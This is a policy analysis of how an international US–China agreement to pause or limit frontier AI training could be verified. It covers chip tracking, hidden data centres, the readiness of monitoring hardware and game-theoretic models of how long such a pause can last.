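In Intelligence Rising, work on verification made cheating harder, but real governments would need years to do it. The most useful devices for checking what happens inside a data centre are still mostly designs. The world is also making more chips, and better algorithms are reducing the number a cheater would need. The date of an agreement therefore affects how well either side could check compliance.

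### What inspectors would have to find out

To enforce a pause or a limit on training, inspectors would need to know how many AI chips a country has, where they are and what they are being used for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes this as a problem of keeping every important chip inside a monitored system. Inspectors have to stop declared data centres from breaking the rules and make sure newly made chips go only to declared data centres. They also have to find hidden compute, meaning chips a country already holds but has not declared. If they can track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins.

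Chips are easier to count because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

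Even when inspectors know who owns the chips, they still have to find the building that holds them. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the chips. A more thorough search would find many more data centres, but mainly large ones. A facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers, which look odd beside such a small building. One with the computing power of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. An image-recognition program that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

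A government trying to hide a data centre could probably hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Electricity records might not reveal it. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply.

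Inspectors who have found the chips still have to learn what the chips are being used for. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one running a finished model for customers. If an agreement allows one and forbids the other, inspectors need some way to see which is happening inside.

### How ready the methods are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-related methods by how close they are to practical use. The methods a treaty would need most are the least mature.

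| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, trade and production records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Usable now | Smuggled chips and chips made in China |
| Satellites and electricity records | Where large data centres are | Usable now | Sites below about 10 megawatts |
| Visits by inspectors | Which chips a declared site holds | Usable now | Needs consent and a large staff |
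| Spies, whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and projects | Usable within a year | Small projects leave few traces |
| Devices that record network traffic | Whether chips are training models or serving customers | One to two years, on an optimistic estimate | Unproven at full scale |
| Meters inside the chips | How much calculation each chip has done | About 5.5 to 8 years until widespread | Owners may tamper with them |

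Meters inside the chips would take years because manufacturers would first have to design them and then wait for new chips to replace old ones. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for the design and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough. Software that recognises training from a cluster's use of power and network capacity is much further along. It has reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the training.

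Network taps may make verification possible sooner, since engineers could add them to existing data centres. A tap copies the data passing between machines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines how inspectors could use the copies. The operator first commits to a record of the traffic and cannot change that record later. Inspectors then pick random samples, and a computer with no outside connection reruns the calculations to check whether they produce the recorded output. If the operator used the chips for training but reported that they were serving customers, some samples should fail to match.

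Much engineering work remains. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that both sides could trust to record the traffic, but gives only a schematic design. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists basic open questions, such as whether an optical signal is strong enough after a tap splits it and whether factories could make enough of the equipment. Cankaya suggests starting with a demonstration at one data centre that only runs finished models.

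Governments could use human inspectors in the meantime. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. The treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If inspectors still could not tell what a data centre was doing, they could have its power shut off, which is fairly easy to confirm.

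Governments can therefore verify a crude pause today if they are willing to turn off a lot of valuable hardware. Better verification devices would let them keep using their chips for permitted work. That would have great commercial value, and few people in either government would support a treaty that shut down most of the AI industry.

Some of the preparation could happen without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the United States could use its export controls as a trial, for instance by having auditors direct live video tours of foreign data centres to confirm that the chips are where the buyer said they would be. This would test the procedures, but China would see it as enforcement of rules it objects to, so the trial would probably do little to build trust. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington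 think tank IFP, recommends that the government and industry form a consortium to build test sites and eventually a fully verifiable data centre.

### How much a country could hide

The AI Futures Project published the most optimistic detailed estimates in Plan A, its proposal for a US–China agreement. The Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, summarises them in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side could audit. The project expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years to prepare. It thinks the countries could find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country training AI on the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

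The project's Daniel Kokotajlo gave similar figures in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He said that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. He also said that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Alexander applies the 1.5% to each country's own chips. But a reader's comment under the project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quotes one of its supplements, which uses the world's compute instead. According to the quoted passage, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The choice of base matters a lot because, if China has 10% of the world's compute, 1.4% of the world total is 14% of China's own.

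The project also estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an AI-driven surge in capability about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. This allows a rough check on the claim about a decade. Suppose the leading company has 15% of the world's compute and would need one year to turn automated research into a decisive lead. A hidden project with a tenth as much, or 1.5% of the world's compute, would need about six years. A hidden project with 1.5% of China's compute, or 0.15% of the world's, would have a hundredth as much as the leading company. It would need about 36 years if the second tenfold cut slows progress as much as the first.

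| Hidden compute | Years needed if a tenfold cut slows progress 3.5 times | 6 times | 8 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5% of the world's | 3.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1.5% of China's | 12 | 36 | 64 |

The project's model of secret programmes also includes other factors, such as the chance that the other side discovers them. Even so, the estimate of more than a decade seems reliable for a small hidden project but doubtful for a large one.

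Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had received between 290,000 and 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at around 20 million, so smugglers had moved roughly 1.5% to 8% of it. Sales records alone would therefore be unlikely to locate 98.5% of the world's chips. But many smuggled chips may be in large data centres that satellites can see, so they are not necessarily hidden, and China would have to declare them if it signed an agreement.

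The figures also depend on the United States carrying out the plan competently, both countries tracking new chips from the factory, and neither letting the other steal its best models. Algorithms must improve slowly too. Plan A would make AI companies publish their research, so a secret project could copy any new method, though not the chips.

Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. Engineers have started developing equipment that would restrict a data centre to running finished models, but they need to do much more. The project also wants faster work on auditing tools that protect private data and on reliable lie detectors, which could expose a secret programme through the people involved. It doesn't know how soon laboratories will be able to tell whether they can prevent the theft of their models. A decade of safety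 may be enough, since the project gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, as Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

### What gets easier and what gets harder

Trust in monitoring equipment should grow with time. A government will not rely on a device that its rival could have secretly altered, and Aarne and Petrie think overcoming this suspicion would take a patient international process. They expect a basic system fairly quickly and a very reliable one later. One safeguard against tampering is to put two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and have the device lock if their outputs differ. Another is to test random chips from the production line in detail. If inspectors test one in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching a manufacturer that has altered 1,000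 chips, and a 99% chance if it has altered 5,000.

Ansari argues that when these devices are used to monitor a government, they don't have to be impossible to break as long as tampering leaves evidence, because the other side can then respond. The seals that nuclear inspectors use also show evidence of tampering.

But the number of chips is growing much faster than any inspectorate could. If the world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents grew 2.2-fold a year, the rate assumed earlier for Nvidia's output, it would reach about 97 million in two years. If inspectors could not account for 5% of the stock, the missing amount would rise from 1 million H100-equivalents to nearly 5 million. Growth in declared compute would also leave less time to respond to a breakout.

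Inspectors can count most of the world's chips because they pass through Taiwan, but the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei are harder to count because they never leave China. Huawei's 2026 output is small compared with Nvidia's, but it could equal as many as 750,000 H100s, nearly 4% of the world's stock. If Washington could not count those chips, it would be unable to account for more than twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects to go missing.

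Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is impossible today because such plants are too large and complex. A declared factory that under-reports its output seems a more realistic danger, and only inspectors inside Chinese plants could rule it out. Growth in China's chip industry would strengthen Beijing's bargaining position, but Washington would then need more intrusive inspections before it could sign.

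Algorithmic progress may be the biggest difficulty in the long run. It reduces the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, so negotiators have to keep lowering any compute limit. Developers can also improve an existing model with less than 1% of the compute originally used to train it, and they are learning to spread training across distant sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, and it is unclear whether the method can keep pace with frontier training. If it can, a government could break an agreement without housing the training in one large building that satellites could find.

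Scher and colleagues conclude that delay makes an agreement harder to verify. They say their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it now, but warn that AI-driven research, the spread of hardware and a less concentrated chip industry become more likely the longer governments wait.

### The period when checking is easiest

Together, these trends can leave a middle period in which a deal is easiest to check. It begins when inspectors have devices that can monitor declared data centres without shutting them down. It ends when a hidden site too small to find is big enough to be dangerous. If a dangerous project needs S H100-equivalents today, inspectors can reliably find sites down to size L, and the requirement shrinks by a factor of g each year, the number of years until it ends is

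T = ln(S / L) / ln(g)

Suppose a dangerous project now needs 1 million H100-equivalents and the requirement falls by two-thirds every year. It would reach 10,000, about the smallest site that satellites reliably detect, in 4.2 years. If monitoring devices took a year and a half to be ready, the middle period would last the remaining 2.7 years or so.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10,000 is enough, starting from 100,000 | Years until 10,000 is enough, starting from 1 million |
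| --- | --- | --- |
| To a half | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| To a third | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| To a fifth | 1.4 | 2.9 |

There may be no such period. If a dangerous project needs only 100,000 H100-equivalents today and the requirement falls to a fifth of its previous level each year, hidden sites become a serious problem before the devices are ready. If the agreement depends on meters inside the chips, the same is true in nearly every case, because the meters would take at least five and a half years to become widespread. That is soon enough only if the requirement starts at 1 million H100-equivalents and falls at the slowest rate considered.

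The numbers are illustrative, and the ability to verify an agreement would fade gradually. Satellites are only one source of evidence, as FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also notes. A whistleblower can reveal a site of any size. An agreement that tracked new chips from the start would also remain verifiable for longer, because a country that cheated could use only the chips it had hidden before signing.

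Governments can influence when the period starts and ends. Funding network taps would make it start earlier. Limiting research into more efficient algorithms or improving detection would make it end later. If inspectors could reliably find sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, the period would last another 2.1 years, assuming the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. But AI systems that automate research could speed up algorithmic progress so much that the period ended within months.

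China's chip industry probably won't catch up before the 2030s. On the AI Futures Project's schedule, the monitoring devices could be ready around 2028 if serious work started soon. A Chinese government that waited for parity in compute might therefore start negotiating after the best time for verification had passed, partly because its own chip factories had made verification harder.

### When inspections endanger the side being inspected

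A country can find even a reliable inspection unacceptable if it reveals too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main reason governments so seldom limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a country's arms to show that it is complying, but the same information can help a rival attack it. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, they cannot agree, even though both would save money by building fewer weapons.

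Coe and Vaynman examine the great powers' arms races before the Second World War, the superpowers' arms races during the Cold War, and Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War. In Iraq, inspectors looking for concealed weapons wanted access to the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein, but what they learned there could also have helped the United States to overthrow him.

A country that is behind in AI has particular reasons to worry about revealing its compute. If Washington is offering China generous terms because it overestimates China's compute, an accurate count would end that advantage, possibly before negotiations ended. Satellites can already see China's few large AI data centres, but inspectors would also learn which ones hold the best chips and how they get their power and cooling, which would help a saboteur. And if a third of China's compute is smuggled, American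 officials could use a full inventory with serial numbers to work out which suppliers to shut down.

Verification would expose the leading side too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it could leak sensitive information, and American laboratories probably have more valuable training methods to protect. Because inspections might reveal American secrets to China as well as China's weakness to the United States, each government would have reason to demand wide access to the other's sites while restricting access to its own.

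Time can ease this conflict in two ways. A stronger China would have less to fear from an honest count, although the forecasts of chip production suggest that this could take a decade. Better verification devices might help much sooner, by showing that a data centre has trained nothing new without revealing what it contains. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) predicts that early research will reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns it raises. Governments that simply wait will not get this benefit, because somebody has to design the devices and persuade both sides to trust them.

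### Agreements that need little inspection

Governments can start with commitments that don't require them to open their data centres. A channel for reporting accidents to each other needs no inspectors, because if one side failed to report an accident, the other would be no worse off than it was without the channel. Exchanging methods for testing models doesn't need inspectors either, as long as nobody has to hand over the models or the results.

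The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026 also involves no inspections, but in this case because it would be extremely hard to check whether a human really approved a military operation. Harack finds that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles, since inspectors would have to examine the weapons themselves. The two sides can make such a promise early only if each is willing to take the other's word, and neither would rely on it in a war.

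*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods by how much access they need. Some, such as satellite images, need little or no help from the country being observed. Others need its permission, and the rest depend on rules about the hardware. This suggests that countries could limit the size or number of the largest data centres before they limit training, because each side could check the data centres from space. A data centre limit would be a weak restraint, since a country could train models at several smaller sites. It would also constrain the United States far more than China, so the United States would want something in return.

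A register of new chips would need more openness. Each government could report how many AI chips its factories made and which declared sites received them, with auditors at the factories but not in the data centres. China would have to reveal how little it produces, which could weaken its position in later talks, but it would not have to disclose what its existing data centres contain or what its laboratories are working on. A register that began in 2027 would leave far fewer chips untraced than one that began in 2030, even if the two countries took until 2030 to agree on what the chips could be used for.

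American and Chinese engineers could begin designing monitoring devices even earlier, using open-source components and a test site with no commercial models on it. Aarne and Petrie point out that open designs already exist for some of the parts. Both countries could look for hidden weaknesses in the equipment before either had to depend on it, without exposing their real data centres.

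## A model of how long a pause can hold

A government that catches its rival cheating on a pause needs time to respond before the rival catches up or pulls ahead. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much time it would have. Gan concludes that a pause gets harder to sustain the longer it lasts, even if both sides keep to it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating in the second year can catch up faster than one that starts in the first.

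The pause in the main example begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering. Both countries stop developing more capable models but continue safety research and keep adding chips. The leading country is six months ahead. At full speed, it would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

### How a six-month lag becomes a 12-month catch-up time

In Gan's model, the trailing side advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leading side, for instance by copying its algorithms. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, a. Learning closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month, δ. If the leading side halts when the gap is G, the catch-up time is

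T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ × G / a)

Suppose the leading side halts when it is 60 points ahead on some scale of capability. The trailing side at first gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from learning from the leading side. As the gap shrinks, there is less left to learn. With 30 points to go, learning adds only 4 points a month, and near the end the trailing side gains little more than the 2 points from its own research. The first 30 points take just under four months and the last 30 take more than eight, so catching up takes about 12 months, compared with six at the initial speed.

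Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which put the American lead at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan worked backwards from these judgments to find how much of China's progress must come from learning, a share nobody has measured directly. The simple formula gives 94% for a four-month lead, 80% for a six-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

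The evidence for the lag is stronger. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its cyber capabilities index, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

If these figures are right, the United States could pause alone for up to a year before China overtook it. In Gan's simulation, a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month pause cuts this to 29% if only the leading side pauses, and to 27% if both sides do. The leading side therefore gains little from the trailing side's agreement in the first year. It gains much more over two years, because a 24-month pause by both sides cuts the risk to 7%.

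These low figures apply only if the danger ends as soon as one country finishes developing the most advanced AI. If the other country carries on developing it and takes its own risks, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month mutual pause is 79%.

### The two conditions for a deal

Each government in the model faces four possible outcomes.

| Outcome for a government | Value |
| --- | --- |
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
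| Both sides pause | 2.5 |
| Both sides race | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while its rival breaks out | 0.6 |

Gan builds these values from simpler ones. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4. The two sides expect to share control equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

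Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both governments race. Monitoring can change this if it makes a breakout risky enough. Let m be the rate at which inspectors would detect a breakout, in findings per month, and let w be the response window in months. The chance that they detect it in time is 1 − e^(−m × w). If they do, the other side resumes development and the cheater gets only the 1.0 from racing. Cheating doesn't pay when

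3.2 × e^(−m × w) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−m × w)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to m ≥ 0.383 / w. A shorter response window therefore requires more intense monitoring.

The other condition is that both governments must be willing to pay for the monitoring. Gan assumes that it costs each of them 27 × m. They would get 1.0 by racing, so they accept only if 2.5 − 27 × m ≥ 1.0, which means that m can be at most 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if

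w ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. If either side has less time than this to respond to a breakout, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating outweighs the benefit of the pause.

The threat to resume development also has to be believable. In this example it is, because a government that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

Deterrence in this sense is fairly weak. To deter a breakout, inspectors need only a 32% chance of detecting it in time, because the cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. If a government cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. A cautious leading side might want at least a 90% chance of catching its rival. With a 12-month window, that would take more than three times as much monitoring as either side is willing to buy.

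### Why support ends at month 18.9

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. The trailing side's own research could therefore go twice as fast after a year of pausing. The capability gap would be the same, but a breakout would close it sooner.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
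| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but paying for them would leave each government with a payoff of 0.70, and both would rather race for a payoff of 1.0. In Powell's theory, a shift in power can destroy a deal. A government that compared only the two sides' AI models would miss the shift here.

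*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, makes a similar argument about the AI Futures Project's Plan A, using much larger numbers. Forethought calculates that compute would grow about a hundredfold in the first three years of that agreement. If the agreement then collapsed, an AI-driven surge in capability would happen about 25 times faster than at the start. Each government would know this and might break out of the agreement first for fear that the other was about to.

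Compute is growing more slowly than Gan assumes. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that global AI compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which is a doubling about every nine months. Refitting Gan's equations to that rate, with the other inputs unchanged, moves the last supportable date to about month 26. If compute doubled every three months, Gan finds that support would end at month 10.9.

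### What would make the pause last longer

The cost of monitoring and the speed of the response both have large effects on how long the pause can last.

| Cost of monitoring | Last supportable month if the response is immediate | If it takes one month | If it takes two months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Twice the baseline | Never starts | Never starts | Never starts |

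At the baseline cost, each month of delay in resuming development shortens the agreement by about four months. A leading side that had dispersed its researchers or sold its spare computing time might easily need two months to restart.

Gan's pause is due to last 36 months. A country that broke out at month 31.8, the figure in the first row, would have only 4.2 months before the leading side restarted on schedule. That is too little time to catch up, so the figure does not mark the month when the agreement fails.

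The same reasoning suggests a shorter pause. At the baseline cost, support ends at month 18.9, when catching up would take 6.9 months. If both sides planned from the start to resume just before month 26, a breakout after month 18.9 would come too late to succeed. A pause of slightly less than 12 months would keep the leading side ahead even if it never noticed the cheating.

In Gan's main example, the trailing side builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leading side. Gan also considers an agreement that commits both sides to the same safety research and lets inspectors confirm that they are doing it. In the simulation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%.

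Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk assumed in the bargaining example, lowering it to 6.8%. A mutual pause is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, which makes cheating less tempting and gives both governments more to spend on monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the pause holds until month 25.5. The pause would last longer than in the baseline even if inspecting the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by up to 27%. In Aarne and Petrie's simpler model, a larger cut in the risk also makes an agreement more stable.

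The trailing side could offer matched safety research without giving up any chips, but inspectors might struggle to verify it. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, since most projects probably mix the two. It suggests making companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research. A company that used the programme to improve its models would then also help its competitors. Between countries, though, the leading side might worry that publication would help the trailing side catch up.

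The most direct way to keep the response window from shrinking is to stop adding compute. Forethought favours starting with a ban on new chip factories and data centres, alongside slow, controlled improvements in software. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's writers, defends letting compute grow. It argues that extra compute would let developers choose safer but less efficient methods, and that governments can guard chips more easily than algorithms. But it concedes that more compute also makes inspection harder.

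A rising country dislikes a freeze on compute more than any other term, so China would probably want something substantial in return.

The leading side can lengthen the response window by making its discoveries harder to copy. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the trailing side learns from the leader raises the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the speed of the trailing side's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months. Measures that China resents, such as restrictions on distillation and chips, could therefore make Washington more comfortable with a pause. They would also let Washington pause alone for longer, so it would need China's agreement less.

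### When the race is too dangerous to threaten

In the bargaining example, a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan's own simulation of a race gives 80%, and with that figure the agreement cannot work at first.

The threat to resume development is not credible if racing is too dangerous. At an 80% chance of catastrophe, a government that has discovered a breakout would get 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 from racing and at least zero from waiting, so it would wait. Its rival can foresee this and has no reason to fear discovery, however good the monitoring is.

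Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive. After 6.1 months, the leading side would rather race than let a breakout succeed, so its threat to race becomes believable. Meanwhile, the response window shrinks, and the agreement stops being supportable at month 10.4. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement is therefore supportable for only about four months, and both sides would have to get through the first six months without effective deterrence.

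If the race is much safer, the governments have less to gain from pausing and won't pay for much monitoring. When full-speed development by one country carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a race between the two countries has a 28% chance of catastrophe. The threat to resume is then believable from the start, but the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

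Fear of a race makes a leading side more willing to sign an agreement, but Gan's result suggests that a very frightened government may sign one it would not enforce. A trailing side that approaches Washington just after a serious accident could have the same problem, since it would also need to be confident that it would respond if the United States cheated. A penalty that hurt the cheater without restarting the race would help, but Gan's game doesn't include one.

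### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan chose the values of survival and control for illustration and writes that no evidence guides them. The cost of monitoring is also an assumption. Doubling it prevents the agreement from starting, and halving it lets the pause run almost to its end, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The result depends little on how fast AI advances. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, support would end at month 19.1.

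The leading side could cheat too, and the model is weaker on this point. Gan derives the time available to answer a breakout by the trailing side, but assumes 12 months for answering one by the leading side. That window would probably also shrink as the leading side's compute grows. If 12 months of full-speed progress were enough to make the leading side's breakout decisive, the last supportable date would move from month 18.9 to month 12.4. If the leading side needed the full 18 months of progress, the date would stay at month 18.9.

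The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive, which may be its most doubtful assumption. Suppose the trailing side breaks out at the start and the leading side fails to respond for the full 36 months. The trailing side overtakes it, but then slows down because it has nobody to learn from. The leading side resumes on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6. The breakout succeeds only if the trailing side can turn its lead into a lasting advantage before then, for example by disabling its rival's data centres.

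Another difficulty is that Gan's model assumes a large breakout. The trailing side secretly resumes its normal research programme, which would be hard to hide from inspectors who could see into declared data centres. A hidden project would have much less compute. The Plan A post cites a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, roughly a twentieth of what China has. If the project's own research had a twentieth of the usual compute and it could still learn from the leading side as before, Gan's equations give a catch-up time that starts at about 20 months and stays above the critical window for the whole 36-month pause. But a small project would also be harder for inspectors to detect, so each unit of monitoring would probably cost more.

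The 27 × m covers only the resources that governments spend on monitoring. It leaves out the secrets that inspections reveal, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. The inspectors in the model also never raise false alarms, although a mistaken accusation could end a real pause.

Gan examines one review date at a time, but governments that expected the pause to fail at month 19 might start cheating earlier, and those that expected to renew it many times might behave better. Even when the agreement could hold, racing is also stable, as in Abraham and colleagues' model, so Gan's model doesn't show that governments would choose a pause.

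### What waiting for compute does to a pause

Gan's trailing side has very little research capacity of its own. The table shows what happens as that capacity grows while the capability lag stays at six months. In every row but the last, the trailing side also relies less on learning, so its overall starting speed stays the same.

| Trailing side's research capacity compared with the leader's | Compute that would provide it | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Last supportable month at the baseline cost |
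| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13% | 1.7% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 7% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 18% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71% | 50% | 6.0 | Never starts |
| 100% | 100% | 4.4 | Never starts |

China's compute is much closer to 10% of America's than to 1.7%. If Chinese laboratories used their compute as productively as American laboratories do, the same equations would give a catch-up time of about 8.6 months and an agreement that held only until about month 6. Either Chinese research gets less out of each chip, perhaps because the chips are worse or more widely scattered, or the AI Futures Project's guess of a year is too long.

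For a trailing side that learns nothing from the leader, Gan gives the formula

T = (1/γ) × ln(1 + (1 − e^(−γ × L)) × e^(−γ × d) / κ)

Here L is the capability lag in months, d is the month of the pause, and κ is the trailing side's research capacity as a fraction of the leader's. Research capacity grows at rate γ, about 0.058 a month if capacity doubles every year. With equal compute and a six-month lag, the catch-up time at the start of the pause is 4.4 months. This is shorter than the lag because the leading side made the same progress with fewer chips than the trailing side has now.

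Compute parity would give the trailing side more leverage. The leading side could halt alone for only 4.4 months instead of 12, so it would need an agreement much more. But the agreement would also be much harder to sustain, because deterring a breakout would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either government would pay for at the baseline cost.

If monitoring cost half the baseline, the critical window would be 3.45 months and an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would hold only until about month 5. For the agreement to last until month 18.9, as in the main example, monitoring would have to cost slightly less than a quarter of the baseline. A Chinese government that planned to wait for parity would therefore have a strong interest in cheaper monitoring, though the tools that might provide it are still mostly at the design stage.

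A wider capability lag could make up for equal compute. If both sides had equal compute and the trailing side learned nothing from the leader, an agreement could start at the baseline cost with a lag of at least 11.6 months. The required lag falls to 7.3 months if the trailing side has half the leader's compute and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter. But a country that reached equal compute would more likely see its lag shrink.

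If the two countries were also equal in capability, neither would have a head start to protect it, and a country that broke the agreement would take the lead at once. Whether a pause could hold would then depend on how large a decisive lead had to be. If six months of full-speed progress were enough, no agreement could start at the baseline cost, but if it took 12 months, the agreement could last until month 12.4.

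Waiting does have one advantage in the model. The main example gives each side half the control if they race, but a leading side with far more compute would expect a larger share. Gan assumes the agreement preserves those shares, so a weak trailing side gains little from the pause and has more to gain from a breakout. If the leading side's share is 55%, support ends at month 10.8, and at 60% it ends at month 2.9. Above about 62%, the agreement cannot start at the baseline cost.

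Parity could remove that source of temptation, but it would also shorten the response window. Gan doesn't link the two effects, though the equations allow a rough comparison. If monitoring costs half the baseline, the pause holds until about month 25 with the original compute gap and a 60% share for the leading side, but only until about month 5 with equal compute and equal shares. On these figures, waiting for parity shortens the pause by about 20 months in exchange for fairer terms.

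All these months count from the start of the pause, so they are not deadlines for China to sign. In Plan A, for example, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029 but pause only in 2035. The response window depends on how much compute each side has when the pause begins, so signing early would not preserve a long window if the trailing side caught up in compute before then. According to Forethought, Plan A would let that happen, with the American compute advantage over China falling from ten to one before the deal to less than two to one by 2040.

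## Terms that make an early agreement less risky

A country that accepts a pause or a compute limit while it is behind risks staying behind for good. The leading country worries that it will hold back while its rival catches up. Terms that preserve the gap therefore reassure Washington and alarm Beijing, and terms that close it do the reverse. Negotiators can ease both fears somewhat by setting rules for when each obligation starts and how it changes and ends.

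### Starting with low-cost steps

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations. An appendix describes one way to reach that ban in six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

| Stage | What the governments do | What the trailing side gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Issue a joint declaration, promise not to be first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin research on verification | Very little |
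| 2 | Set up secure channels, exchange yearly confidential reports on powerful systems and data centres, and give notice of major training runs | Secrecy about its compute |
| 3 | Negotiate the training ban and test ways to check how chips are used | Some access for inspectors |
| 4 | Put the full treaty into force | Freedom to train larger models |

In the last two stages, governments solve the remaining safety problems and then develop superintelligence carefully.

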